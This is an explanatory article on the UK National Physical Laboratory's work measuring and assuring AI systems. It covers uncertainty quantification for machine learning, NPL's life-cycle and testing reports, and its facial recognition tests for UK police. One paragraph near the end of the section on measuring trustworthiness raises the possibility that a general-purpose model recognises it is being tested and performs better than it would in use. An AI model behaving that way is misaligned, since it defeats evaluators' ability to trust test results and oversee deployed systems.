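# The UK National Physical Laboratory's work on AI measurement, assurance and standards

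## What the National Physical Laboratory is and why it works on AI

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), in Teddington, south-west London, is the United Kingdom's national metrology (measurement science) institute and maintains the country's measurement standards. Most of its work concerns physical measurement, including atomic clocks, radiation doses in cancer treatment and the calibration of satellites. It also tests artificial intelligence systems and develops methods for testing them. It has measured the error rates of facial recognition software used by police forces, and it studies how to quantify the uncertainty in machine learning models' outputs. It also has a leading role in two newer bodies, the AI Standards Hub and the Centre for AI Measurement.

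According to NPL's own history, the Royal Society appointed the laboratory's first director, Richard Glazebrook, on 1 January 1900, and Queen Victoria granted the laboratory Bushy House in Teddington later that year. It began with 22 scientists and engineers. According to the Science Museum Group's *National Physical Laboratory* page, their job was to standardise and verify instruments, test materials and determine physical constants. In a 1902 speech that NPL quotes, the Prince of Wales called the laboratory "the first instance of the State taking part in scientific research", although the Royal Society controlled it for the first 18 years.

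NPL is a public corporation wholly owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). NPL (2026) reported revenue of £200.8 million for 2025 and an average staff of 1,451 full-time equivalents, of whom 1,042 were technical. A little under half of the revenue, £95.1 million, came from the National Measurement System, which DSIT (2025) describes as the laboratories and capabilities that underpin the UK's metrology. NPL's revenue comes mainly from long-term government contracts and competitively won grants. The accounts divide revenue only into the National Measurement System and everything else, so they give no figure for AI.

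*A Beginner's Guide to Measurement* (Goldsmith, 2010), an NPL publication, listed four laboratories that shared the role of national metrology institute in the UK. NPL held most of the national standards, while the others looked after chemical and biochemical standards, flow, and parts of mass, length and volume. NPL's statement that each country has only one national metrology institute therefore slightly oversimplifies the UK's arrangement.

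### How a shop scale gets its authority

A customer puts some apples on an electronic shop scale, and it reads 1.000 kg. The measurand, the quantity the measurement is meant to determine, is the mass of the apples. But the scale senses the force with which the apples press down and converts that into a mass. With AI systems, the gap between what a test records and what the user wants to know can be much wider.

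The customer has reason to trust the reading because the scale has been checked against a more accurate standard, which has itself been checked against a still more accurate one. Lancashire County Council has described this chain for its own trading standards service. Inspectors test traders' scales with weights called working standards. The service compares these with its more accurate local standards once a year, and has the local standards compared with national secondary standards every five years. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a government regulator, now maintains those secondary standards, according to its *Legal metrology* guidance for local authorities.

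The definition of the kilogram is at the top of the chain. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in France, and NPL kept the UK's official copy, number 18. The cylinder gained and lost atoms, which was a problem because its mass defined the unit. Scientists have since redefined the kilogram in terms of a constant of nature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that the change has had little effect on weighing in shops.

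Each comparison in the chain is a calibration. UKAS's *LAB 14 Guidance on the calibration of weighing machines* describes calibration as obtaining metrological values for a measuring device or a reference standard, and distinguishes it from adjustment and verification, which people often confuse with it. A technician who puts a certified 1,000 g weight on a scale and records a reading of 1,002 g is calibrating the scale. Altering the scale until it reads 1,000 g is adjustment, which usually invalidates the earlier calibration. Deciding whether the 2 g error is within the legal limit is verification.

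Each of these comparisons is imperfect, and the errors build up down the chain. Goldsmith gives illustrative figures for a manufacturer: 0.001% for the national standard, 0.01% for a calibration laboratory, 0.05% for the company's master item, 0.1% for its production equipment and 1% for the final product. For a mass of one kilogram, that is an increase from 10 milligrams to 10 grams. Measurement uncertainty is how widely the true value could plausibly lie around the measured value, and metrologists regard a result without it as unfinished. A blog post from the AI Standards Hub compares this to a weather forecast, where a prediction of rain is incomplete without its likelihood.

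All this depends on traceability. A result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons links it to a reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step. A traceable result may still have an uncertainty too large for its purpose. For example, a traceable bathroom scale is not precise enough to weigh out a drug. NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019) warns of this problem and adds that a traceable result may still contain mistakes.

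### Standards, checks and AI assurance

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out terms, requirements or test methods. Following it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes international standards, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body. Conformity assessment is checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard, and certification is one form of it. Approved bodies, some of them local authorities, carry out conformity assessment for weighing instruments.

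The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses testing and calibration laboratories, including NPL, against ISO 17025, a standard that covers their competence and impartiality. In 2025 NPL completed a four-year cycle of UKAS assessments against ISO 17025 and two related standards, and reported no major non-conformities.

The roles are less settled for AI. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system does what its supplier claims and what risks it carries. NPL has sometimes used the term to include reducing those risks too. A framework for the UK public sector, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, distinguishes testing, evaluation and assurance, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Testing covers the whole system, including its interfaces and data flows, while evaluation covers the AI model inside it. Assurance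 is the confidence people can draw from both.

In the UK, specialist assurance providers, developers, buyers and regulators all do some of this work. In September 2026, NPL asked them for evidence about what they cannot yet test. Crick (2026) wrote in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but a buyer also needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result carries over to a workplace with different data and different human oversight. Anyone who calibrates scales would recognise the first two needs. The third is harder to meet because an AI system's error rate, unlike the mass of a bag of apples, depends on where and on whom someone uses it.

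### NPL's argument for a role in AI

NPL made its case for working on AI in a position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The case rests on independence, experience with uncertainty and traceability, and an international network. Duncan had already set out most of the same reasoning in a shorter blog post, *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, written ahead of a summit in March 2025.

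Independence is the easiest of these to accept. A metrology institute does not sell AI systems, so it can test competing companies' products without a stake in which one does best. But this independence is only from vendors. A government department owns NPL, most of its income comes from government, and some of the AI systems it tests are ones that public bodies want to use. NPL also hopes to offer its AI work to companies as an on-demand service, which would give it paying customers in the industry it assesses. Laboratories in other fields face similar pressures, and accreditation exists partly to limit their influence. Publishing the test method and full results also helps, because outsiders can then judge the work.

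NPL's argument from traceability is more ambitious. NPL says users often cannot see how an AI system reached a decision or where its data came from. Metrology institutes already trace measurement information from a primary standard to the point of use. NPL argues that they could do the same throughout the life of an AI system by recording the origin and quality of the data, estimating its uncertainty, and carrying that uncertainty through the model to the output. They could also supply benchmark datasets made from calibrated measurements for companies to test their products against.

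This is most convincing where the input to the AI is itself a physical measurement. Nearly all of NPL's European projects are of that kind, dealing with heart traces, mammograms, signals from wearable devices and automatic pollen counting. In each case the chain starts with an instrument that somebody can calibrate. It is much less clear what the chain would lead back to for a chatbot, or for a property such as fairness, which has no unit. Goldsmith wrote in 2010 that measurement needs a device that can respond to the thing being measured, which rules out emotional states, for example. He placed some other hard cases, including taste, customer satisfaction and intelligence, under "soft metrology", an attempt to measure things that people otherwise judge by impression.

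Chemistry offers a more encouraging precedent. To measure the lead in a paint sample, a chemist has to separate the lead from everything else, and that step can break the chain of traceability. Chemists get round this with reference materials that resemble real samples, such as soils and foods whose relevant contents are already accurately known. A well-documented benchmark dataset could do a similar job for AI. But it would have a weakness that reference soils don't, because once developers have seen the data, they can train their systems on it, and a good score then means much less.

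The international network matters because a test result is more useful if other countries accept it. In physical metrology, institutes in different countries take turns measuring the same object, and a laboratory with a faulty method tends to get a different result from the others. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) oversees this system, and European institutes also work together through the association EURAMET. NPL wants to use these links to agree methods and vocabulary for AI, but at present this is mainly a hope. The paper acknowledges that metrologists have had a physical infrastructure for over a century but have no comparable digital one.

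NPL's Data Science and AI Department does this work. NPL lists the department's subjects as the provenance and quality of data, uncertainty, interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its output), software quality and the choice of evaluation metrics. The department was publishing on these questions before the position paper came out. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) is a chapter in a book on benchmarking, standardisation and certification. The department also led the writing of a ten-year research plan on AI for the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics.

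### What NPL says it should not do

The position paper openly acknowledges the limits of institutes like NPL. Metrology is slow because it is thorough, and AI developers do not wait for it, so an institute that spends two years validating a test may find that the systems it had in mind are no longer on sale. NPL also points out that metrology institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and concludes that it would be unwise to compete with them or to deploy and maintain large-scale algorithms. AI is only one of the many subjects that NPL's 1,042 technical staff have to cover, which range from timekeeping to nuclear emissions.

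A third limit is expertise. Many of an AI system's risks are what researchers call socio-technical, meaning that they depend on the people and organisations around it, for example on who acts on its output, who can challenge it, and what happens to someone when the system makes a mistake about them. NPL thinks most metrology institutes are unlikely to have the necessary skills in house and recommends that they find partners. This is probably the most serious limit NPL admits, because a laboratory can measure an error rate very well and still be poorly equipped to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

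NPL also thinks that continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms is probably outside its remit, and would leave it to regulators or dedicated organisations that know the relevant field. The same paper says that metrology institutes can test and validate systems throughout their development and use. The two positions are compatible if NPL develops the methods and runs selected tests while others issue and renew the certificates, which is roughly how the work is divided for shop scales. NPL's September 2026 call for evidence fits this division. Crick notes that it concentrated on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, while recognising that governance and regulation also matter.

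Other countries divide these responsibilities differently. NIST, the American institute, accredits laboratories as well as doing measurement work, whereas in the UK accreditation belongs to UKAS. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also deals heavily with the socio-technical questions that NPL would rather share with partners. Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) is closer to NPL as a keeper of national standards, and *Measuring Trust in AI* (Bhandari, 2025) lists both PTB and NIST among the institutes NPL collaborates with. France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), which NPL also counts as a counterpart, has both metrology and testing in its name.

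## How NPL applies measurement science to machine learning

Laboratories often calculate a quantity from others that are easier to measure. To find the density of a metal block, a technician weighs it, measures its volume and divides one by the other. Both measurements have an uncertainty, and the technician needs to know how much uncertainty they give the density. The standard rules are in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. If a formula f gives the result y from independent inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty is:

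u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ)

Here u is the standard uncertainty (the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation), and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the result changes with the input xᵢ.

Suppose the block has a mass of 200 g and a volume of 25 cm³, with standard uncertainties of 0.5 g and 0.1 cm³. Its density is 8.00 g/cm³. The density rises by 0.04 g/cm³ for each extra gram, so the mass contributes 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 g/cm³ to the uncertainty. It falls by 0.32 g/cm³ for each extra cubic centimetre, so the volume contributes 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.032 g/cm³. Squaring the two contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard uncertainty of 0.038 g/cm³ in the density. If the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the 95% interval extends about twice that far either side of 8.00, from about 7.92 to 8.08 g/cm³. The laboratory can also use the calculation to see where better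 equipment would help. Halving the uncertainty in the volume would cut the uncertainty in the density to 0.026 g/cm³, while halving the uncertainty in the mass would cut it only to 0.034 g/cm³.

The law is an approximation. In their 2024 review, Adel and colleagues explain that it works when the formula is close to a straight line over the relevant range and the result follows a normal or similar distribution. Otherwise, the GUM's first supplement recommends a Monte Carlo method. A computer draws thousands of plausible masses and volumes at random and calculates a density from each pair. The spread of these densities gives the uncertainty.

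### When the formula comes from data

Both methods need a formula. In machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples instead of a person deriving a formula from physics. Adel and colleagues treat the trained model as a measurement model, which has the same role as the density formula but adds sources of uncertainty.

One source of uncertainty is noise in the data, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Two patients can give identical sensor signals but have different blood pressures, and collecting more signals of the same kind won't change that. Another source is the model itself, which may be wrong, perhaps because it had too few training examples. This epistemic uncertainty tends to be greatest for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model still returns a prediction that looks no different from its others. Passing the input uncertainties through a fixed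 model, as in the density example, doesn't account for epistemic uncertainty. Many machine learning methods allow for noise in the output but not in the inputs.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, developers train the same neural network several times from different random starting points. Each network gives an estimate and a variance (the square of its standard uncertainty). The total variance is the average of those variances, which represents noise, plus the variance of the estimates, which represents doubt about the model.

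For example, suppose five networks estimate a patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, as 118, 120, 121, 122 and 124 mmHg, each with a standard uncertainty of 8 mmHg. The total variance is 64 + 4, so the combined uncertainty is about 8.2 mmHg. For a second patient, the estimates are 105, 116, 118, 126 and 140 mmHg. The average is again 121, but the networks disagree much more, and the combined uncertainty is about 14 mmHg. The method is useful, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Harris and colleagues add that popular methods produce estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty that are significantly correlated, so the two are less cleanly separated than the equation implies.

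### Checking a stated uncertainty

Testers can check a model's stated uncertainties against cases where they know the right answer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 95% intervals. About 950 of the intervals should contain the true value, but only 880 do. If the predictions are independent, chance would typically move the count by about 7, so a shortfall of 70 means the intervals are too narrow. Harris and colleagues give the example of a clinician who starts a drug treatment because a 95% interval lies wholly above a limit. If the probability that the interval contains the true value is really 80%, the clinician is more confident than they should be.

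A method called conformal prediction corrects the intervals using a separate set of cases, the calibration set. With 999 cases, a tester sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. If that error is 21 mmHg, each new interval extends 21 mmHg either side of the prediction. These intervals will contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is. But this guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means the new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. The guarantee could fail at a clinic whose patients are older than those in the calibration set.

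An average can also hide a failure. If 100 of the 1,000 predictions were for people with an unusual heart rhythm, the 880 successes might include only 30 of those 100 and 850 of the other 900. And a model can achieve perfect coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Harris and colleagues therefore recommend checking the width of the intervals as well as their coverage, and subsets of the data as well as the whole.

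### From the 2024 review to wearable sensors

Adel and colleagues reviewed three areas of NPL's research: explaining neural networks, evaluating uncertainty and preparing training data. The part on explanation mostly surveys methods, such as maps that highlight which parts of an image most affected a network's output. The work on training data came from a project with Lloyd's Register on ships that navigate autonomously. The researchers warn, for instance, that a system trained on pictures of vessels in the Antarctic may be poor at recognising vessels in warm waters, where the ships, light and image quality differ.

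In 2021, NPL researchers set out seven requirements for evaluating uncertainty. The model must fit its training data neither too loosely nor too closely. The evaluation must cover random effects, gaps in the data and uncertainty in the inputs. The method must be principled and need little enough computation to use on large models. These last two requirements conflict. According to the review, methods that need less computation are usually less rigorous.

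The review's clearest example of machine learning inside a traceable measurement comes from thermocouples, temperature sensors that drift when they get very hot. NPL's version contains a small piece of metal with a known melting temperature, so the reading when the metal melts shows how far the sensor has drifted. People used to work out when the metal melted by looking at a graph. NPL's machine-learning software now does this automatically and gives an uncertainty, and the result is still traceable to a physical reference.

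More recent work has focused on whether models' uncertainty estimates are reliable, especially in medicine. The ten-year research plan for Mathmet, the European mathematics and statistics network, proposes a quality framework for choosing and checking models and a standard interface for benchmarking and certifying them. Among NPL's European projects, MedalCare covers heart traces, and MAIBAI is developing a framework for assessing AI that detects disease in images, using mammography as its example. NPL says BioAirMet is contributing to a new standard for automatic monitoring of pollen and fungal spores.

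A fourth project, QUMPHY, studies the signals that smartwatches record by shining light onto the skin and measuring how much comes back as the blood pulses. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that use the raw signal with models that use images or selected features of it. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) then compared eight ways of quantifying uncertainty, applied to two neural networks and two tasks: estimating blood pressure and detecting atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm.

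For blood pressure, the researchers used ten-second recordings from surgical patients, whose true pressure came from a sensor inside an artery. In one test, the same 1,293 patients appeared in both the training and the test data. In the other, they trained the networks on 1,158 patients and tested them on 144 others. The lowest average error for systolic pressure was 8.4 mmHg when the patients were the same and 12.3 mmHg when they were new. Predicting the training data's median for everyone gives an error of about 14.9 mmHg, so on new patients the networks did only slightly better than a prediction that ignores the recordings.

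The stated uncertainties were also less reliable for new patients. With one network and one version of conformal prediction, intervals meant to contain 68% of true systolic values contained almost exactly that share for familiar patients, but only about 61% for new ones. The uncorrected intervals had contained about 66% for new patients, so the correction made coverage worse. The corresponding 95% intervals, however, stayed close to their target for new patients. Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration patients, of whom there were only 45, may have differed too much from the test patients. They also say they may have implemented the correction incorrectly, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

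A study on atrial fibrillation measured the average gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it was right. One correction reduced this gap from 0.071 to 0.048 overall, but increased it from 0.023 to 0.229 among recordings without the condition and from 0.222 to 0.338 among those with it. The study concludes that the correction techniques favour overall reliability at the expense of reliability within each class.

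Part of that difference comes from how they divided the recordings. Suppose a model is 70% confident that each of 100 recordings is normal, and 70 of them are, so its confidence is exactly right. If a tester sorts the recordings by the true answer, the model is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, and its confidence is far from its accuracy in both. A doctor reading the output can't sort by the true answer. It would be fairer to test the model on groups that a doctor can identify beforehand, such as recordings with a poor signal, and Harris and colleagues suggest signal quality as one way to group cases. The test data also included only five people without atrial fibrillation, although those five supplied 9,580 recordings.

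A patient most needs the uncertainty of a single prediction to be right, but Bench and colleagues say that researchers still lack a robust way to measure whether it is.

### A life cycle for AI systems

Developers have to check more than uncertainty. The NPL white paper *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) sets out a three-stage process. Developers can move between the stages in either direction and repeat them for as long as the system is in use.

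The process starts with risk analysis, for which the white paper mainly uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The team decides who is responsible for what, describes how people will use the system, assesses what could go wrong and chooses what to do about it. In a risk register, the team records each harm it identifies, the harm's likelihood and impact, and its decisions. The register will omit any harm that nobody thinks of. NIST's framework doesn't prescribe particular tests or controls, so two teams could both follow it and check different things.

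The next stage is software engineering, which produces a working AI system. An ordinary program that sorts a list wrongly has a bug, but a classifier can get some cases wrong and still be accurate enough overall, so testers need other methods. They can run two implementations on the same data and compare the results, or feed in random and invalid data. They can also alter an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, such as rotating an image, but they have to choose the change carefully because rotating a handwritten 6 can turn it into a 9.

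It is also hard to know when a team has tested enough. Programmers often measure how much of the code their tests run, but this is a poor guide for a neural network. Researchers have proposed measuring the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate, but Levene and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that this works well enough.

In the measurement stage, the team chooses metrics for the properties that matter in the particular application and makes the system meet them. The white paper calls the result a trustworthy and safe AI system. NPL says it has most to offer at this stage, but the stage also has the most unsolved problems in the white paper. People dispute the definition of fairness, there is no consensus on how to measure explainability, and making a system more transparent can reduce privacy. The white paper also assumes that uncertainty quantification, NPL's strongest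 subject, is already part of the system and refers readers elsewhere for it, so the subject is largely missing from NPL's own life cycle.

Levene and colleagues said the next step was to try the process on real cases. *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025) applied it to a wearable medical device. NPL's own staff ran this trial, including two who co-wrote the white paper. A trial by an outside developer would better test whether other people can use the process.

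### Testing for a particular use, and by outsiders

*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up report published as NPL Report MS 62, gives developers more practical advice. It distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the user's needs. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a model trained on brain scans from one part of the world may need adjusting before doctors use it elsewhere, and an explanation that helps a clinician may mean nothing to the patient.

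The paper therefore proposes that an evaluation record state the purpose of the system and of the evaluation, then the scope and the functions under test, then the results, and finally the main flaws to fix. The life cycle would benefit from such a record because a risk register and a finished system don't by themselves show an outsider what the developers measured.

One of the report's examples is weaker. In a set of bank customer records, women made up 56% of those who left and 43% of those who stayed. The authors trained a generative model on the records, produced artificial customers and found almost the same pattern, with 57% and 44%. They take this as a sign that the imbalance has no simple fix. But as the report explains, a generative model copies the patterns in its training data, so the artificial customers add little evidence about real ones. The authors also suggest collecting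 more real data, which would be more informative.

Adel, McCrory and colleagues are mostly positive about third-party testing. Outside testers have no stake in the result and may have skills that the developer lacks. Their findings can also serve as formal evidence for a regulator, and some industries require them. The main risks in the report are that sensitive data could leak and that the developer could be liable if a tester breaks the rules. They recommend checking testers beforehand, limiting their access to data and overseeing their work. They say little about commercial pressure on testers whom the developer pays.

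### Can anyone measure trustworthiness?

One objection to this approach is that trustworthiness isn't a quantity, since it has no unit and no agreed measurand. If a laboratory reported a system's trustworthiness as 0.83, the number would have no clear meaning, however carefully the laboratory evaluated its uncertainty.

NPL's researchers mostly avoid the problem by measuring narrower properties. One such property is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true systolic pressure, for adults whose data the model has not seen. This is a definite quantity that another laboratory could check. Fairness is harder, but people can define parts of it. For example, a tester can submit loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and count how often the decision changes. Adel, McCrory and colleagues accept that explainability is harder still, because two clinicians can reasonably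 disagree about whether the same explanation is good.

This is a good reply for a system with one job, but users, regulators and the public still have to decide which properties to include and how much unfairness to accept in return for accuracy.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are harder to test. Adel and colleagues note that a developer could not practically list every risk in every possible use, and listing every measurand would be just as impractical. A tester can define one for a particular use, such as summarising hospital letters, but the result is little guide to the quality of the model's legal advice. Developers also change their models. Report MS 62 recommends regression tests, which compare a new version with the old one, much like recalibrating a scale after adjusting it. This can be expensive if a supplier updates a model often, and impossible to do properly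 if the supplier doesn't announce the change.

Nearly every method described here assumes that a model's performance in a test represents its performance in use. But a general-purpose model, unlike a set of scales, might recognise that it is being tested and perform better than it would in use. If so, even a precisely defined measurand and a large test set could give the wrong result, and a small stated uncertainty would make that result more misleading. Neither the life cycle white paper nor Report MS 62 offers a way to detect this.

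## How NPL tests police facial recognition

Police facial recognition software judges whether two photographs show the same person. Because this task is narrow, NPL can define what it is measuring far more exactly than it could for a chatbot. UK forces use the software in three ways. In a retrospective search, they compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photographs of people they have previously detained. Live systems scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live systems in March 2026. In an operator-initiated search, an officer uses a phone to photograph somebody and look for a match on the spot.

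NPL's methods are clearest in its test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the retrospective facial recognition software in the Police National Database. Police can search about 19 million custody images in that database and run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results.

### The Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which followed two parts of ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The volunteers came from acting and extras agencies and, for those under 18, the police cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

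One portrait of each volunteer went into a reference database alongside about 180,000 real custody images of some 116,000 people. Those images included about 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). NPL then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database. It ran another 3,914 with the volunteer's own portrait left out, so that any match was a mistake. The two kinds of search give two rates:

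TPIR = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the database

FPIR = searches that return anyone ÷ all searches for people not in the database

TPIR is the true positive identification rate and FPIR the false positive identification rate. Both depend on the face-match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. Without a threshold the software simply lists the nearest faces it can find, even when the person isn't there. Used that way, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. NPL also measured both rates at five thresholds:

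| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | People missed per 1,000 in the database | False results per 1,000 not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more of every 1,000 people who are in the database, but produces 299 more false results for every 1,000 people who are not. The lack of false results at 0.90 does not show that the true rate is zero. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.08% could have produced no false results, and searches using several pictures of the same person are not independent.

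The share of results that are wrong also depends on how many of the people police look for are in the database. If half of 1,000 searches are for people in it, at 0.80 the software would return about 495 right people and 14 wrong ones. If only a tenth are, it would return about 99 right people and 24 wrong ones.

### Differences between groups

At 0.80, the false positive rate varied widely:

| Group | Volunteers | FPIR | Standard error (percentage points) | Expected false results per 1,000 searches |
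|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 | 40 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 | 55 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 | 99 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 4 |

The standard error serves the same purpose here as the standard uncertainty of a density. For Black women, it gives a 95% interval of about 4.8% to 15% for the rate of false results. The 60 Black women supplied roughly 590 searches. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 1.2 percentage points. NPL's figure is larger, probably because software that confuses a woman with somebody else in one photograph may well do so again in another photograph of her.

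Journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The arithmetic is right, since the rate for white women at the 0.80 setting was 0.1%. But that 0.1% probably represents one false positive in about 800 searches. With two, the ratio would have been about 50, and with none it could not have been calculated. The evidence that a large gap exists is much stronger. If the software had the same false positive rate for Black women and Black men, a difference as large as the one NPL found would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests.

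Age mattered too. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

### Whom the police search for

A false match in a retrospective search affects the person whose custody photograph is returned, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV picture. NPL therefore also estimated which demographic groups the falsely matched people would come from. It weighted each group's results by that group's share of searches, first assuming equal shares and then using census and arrest figures.

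At a threshold of 0.70, when each demographic group made up an equal share of the searches, Black women accounted for 37% of the false top matches and white men for 4%. When the shares followed arrest figures instead, the proportion for Black women fell to 9% and the proportion for white men rose to 29%. NPL concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

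If searches followed the arrest figures, 1,000 searches for people outside the database would include about 10 for Black women and 690 for white men. About 130 of the searches would return a false match, and the top match would be a Black woman in about 12 of them and a white man in about 38. There would be more false matches to Black women than searches for Black women, compared with one false match to a white man for every 18 searches for white men. Black women make up a smaller part of the false matches mainly because police arrest few of them, which does not make the software any fairer to those it returns.

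### When does a difference count as equitable?

NPL considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Performance does not vary between groups.
- It varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation is inconsequential for the people concerned when police use the system.

NPL calls a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A difference can miss this threshold because it is small or because the study is small, which is a problem when the threshold is used to test fairness.

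NPL's own figures show that the significance condition can count a larger gap as equitable and a smaller one as not equitable. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 90.1% of the Black women who were in the database and 83.0% of the Black men. This 7-point gap just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The 4-point gap between white and Black volunteers was significant (p = 0.033), partly because those groups were larger.

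Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. With NPL's standard errors, a true gap of 7 points between Black women and Black men would be statistically significant only about half the time. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the software regularly confused 2% of Black women with somebody else, about 30% of samples of 60 would include none of those women. NPL acknowledges that a smaller group of volunteers would have reduced the power of the test, but under its condition, software is more likely to pass when the tester recruits fewer people.

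A better rule would be to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand, and to call the system equitable only if the whole 95% interval falls within that limit. For Black women and Black men at 0.90, the interval runs from roughly zero to 14 points, so the result would be inconclusive under most reasonable limits.

The condition about consequences is closer to what people mean by fairness, but applying it requires knowing what happens to someone after a false match. NPL thinks metrology institutes should work on socio-technical questions like this with partners. The Cognitec report contains no overall verdict on whether the software is equitable.

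### From the test to a police search

The volunteers' photographs were mostly good. Photographers retook smartphone pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, and NPL used versions cropped to the head and shoulders, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The portraits and the test pictures came from the same collection, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. True matches tend to score lower when images are poorer, so a threshold that excludes 8% of true matches in the test could exclude many more in a real investigation. NPL says police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

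The police database is also about 100 times as large as NPL's, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same independent risk of error, an FPIR of 2.7% against 180,000 images would rise to about 94% against 19 million. Real errors cluster around particular people, so the actual rise would be smaller.

The rise would also differ between groups. If custody images had the same demographic breakdown as arrests, the police database would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Since false matches usually come from the same group as the person in the search picture, the error rate could rise much more steeply for white men than for Black women. NPL's test shows that the algorithm performs differently across groups under equal conditions, but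 it can't show how large the gap is in police use.

NPL did not test the people who check the results. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police treat the result as intelligence, which they must corroborate before acting on. These checks should catch many errors. But the software is designed to return the faces most like the suspect's, so its wrong matches also resemble the suspect, and nobody has published how often operators catch them.

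### The NEC and Idemia tests

NPL had used the same volunteers to test NEC's NeoFace for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, which published the results in 2023. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge welcomed the study in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023). The centre noted that live recognition had a very low false positive rate at thresholds of 0.6 or above, with no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender.

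But the centre also criticised the Metropolitan Police for deploying the system before learning its error rates. The police had run ten live trials between 2016 and 2019 at a threshold of 0.55, where NPL's results implied worse performance for Black people. The criticism of the timing is fair, but it is less certain that the system performed worse for Black people in those trials. Scores depend on the algorithm, so 0.55 may not have meant the same thing if the trials used an earlier version. The centre also argued that accuracy leaves out privacy, freedom of assembly and the possibility of over-policing, none of which NPL set out to measure.

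Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that NPL recommends a threshold of 0.64 and that the Home Office has adopted it, but that police can lower it without judicial oversight.

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs and got a perfect result. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec.)

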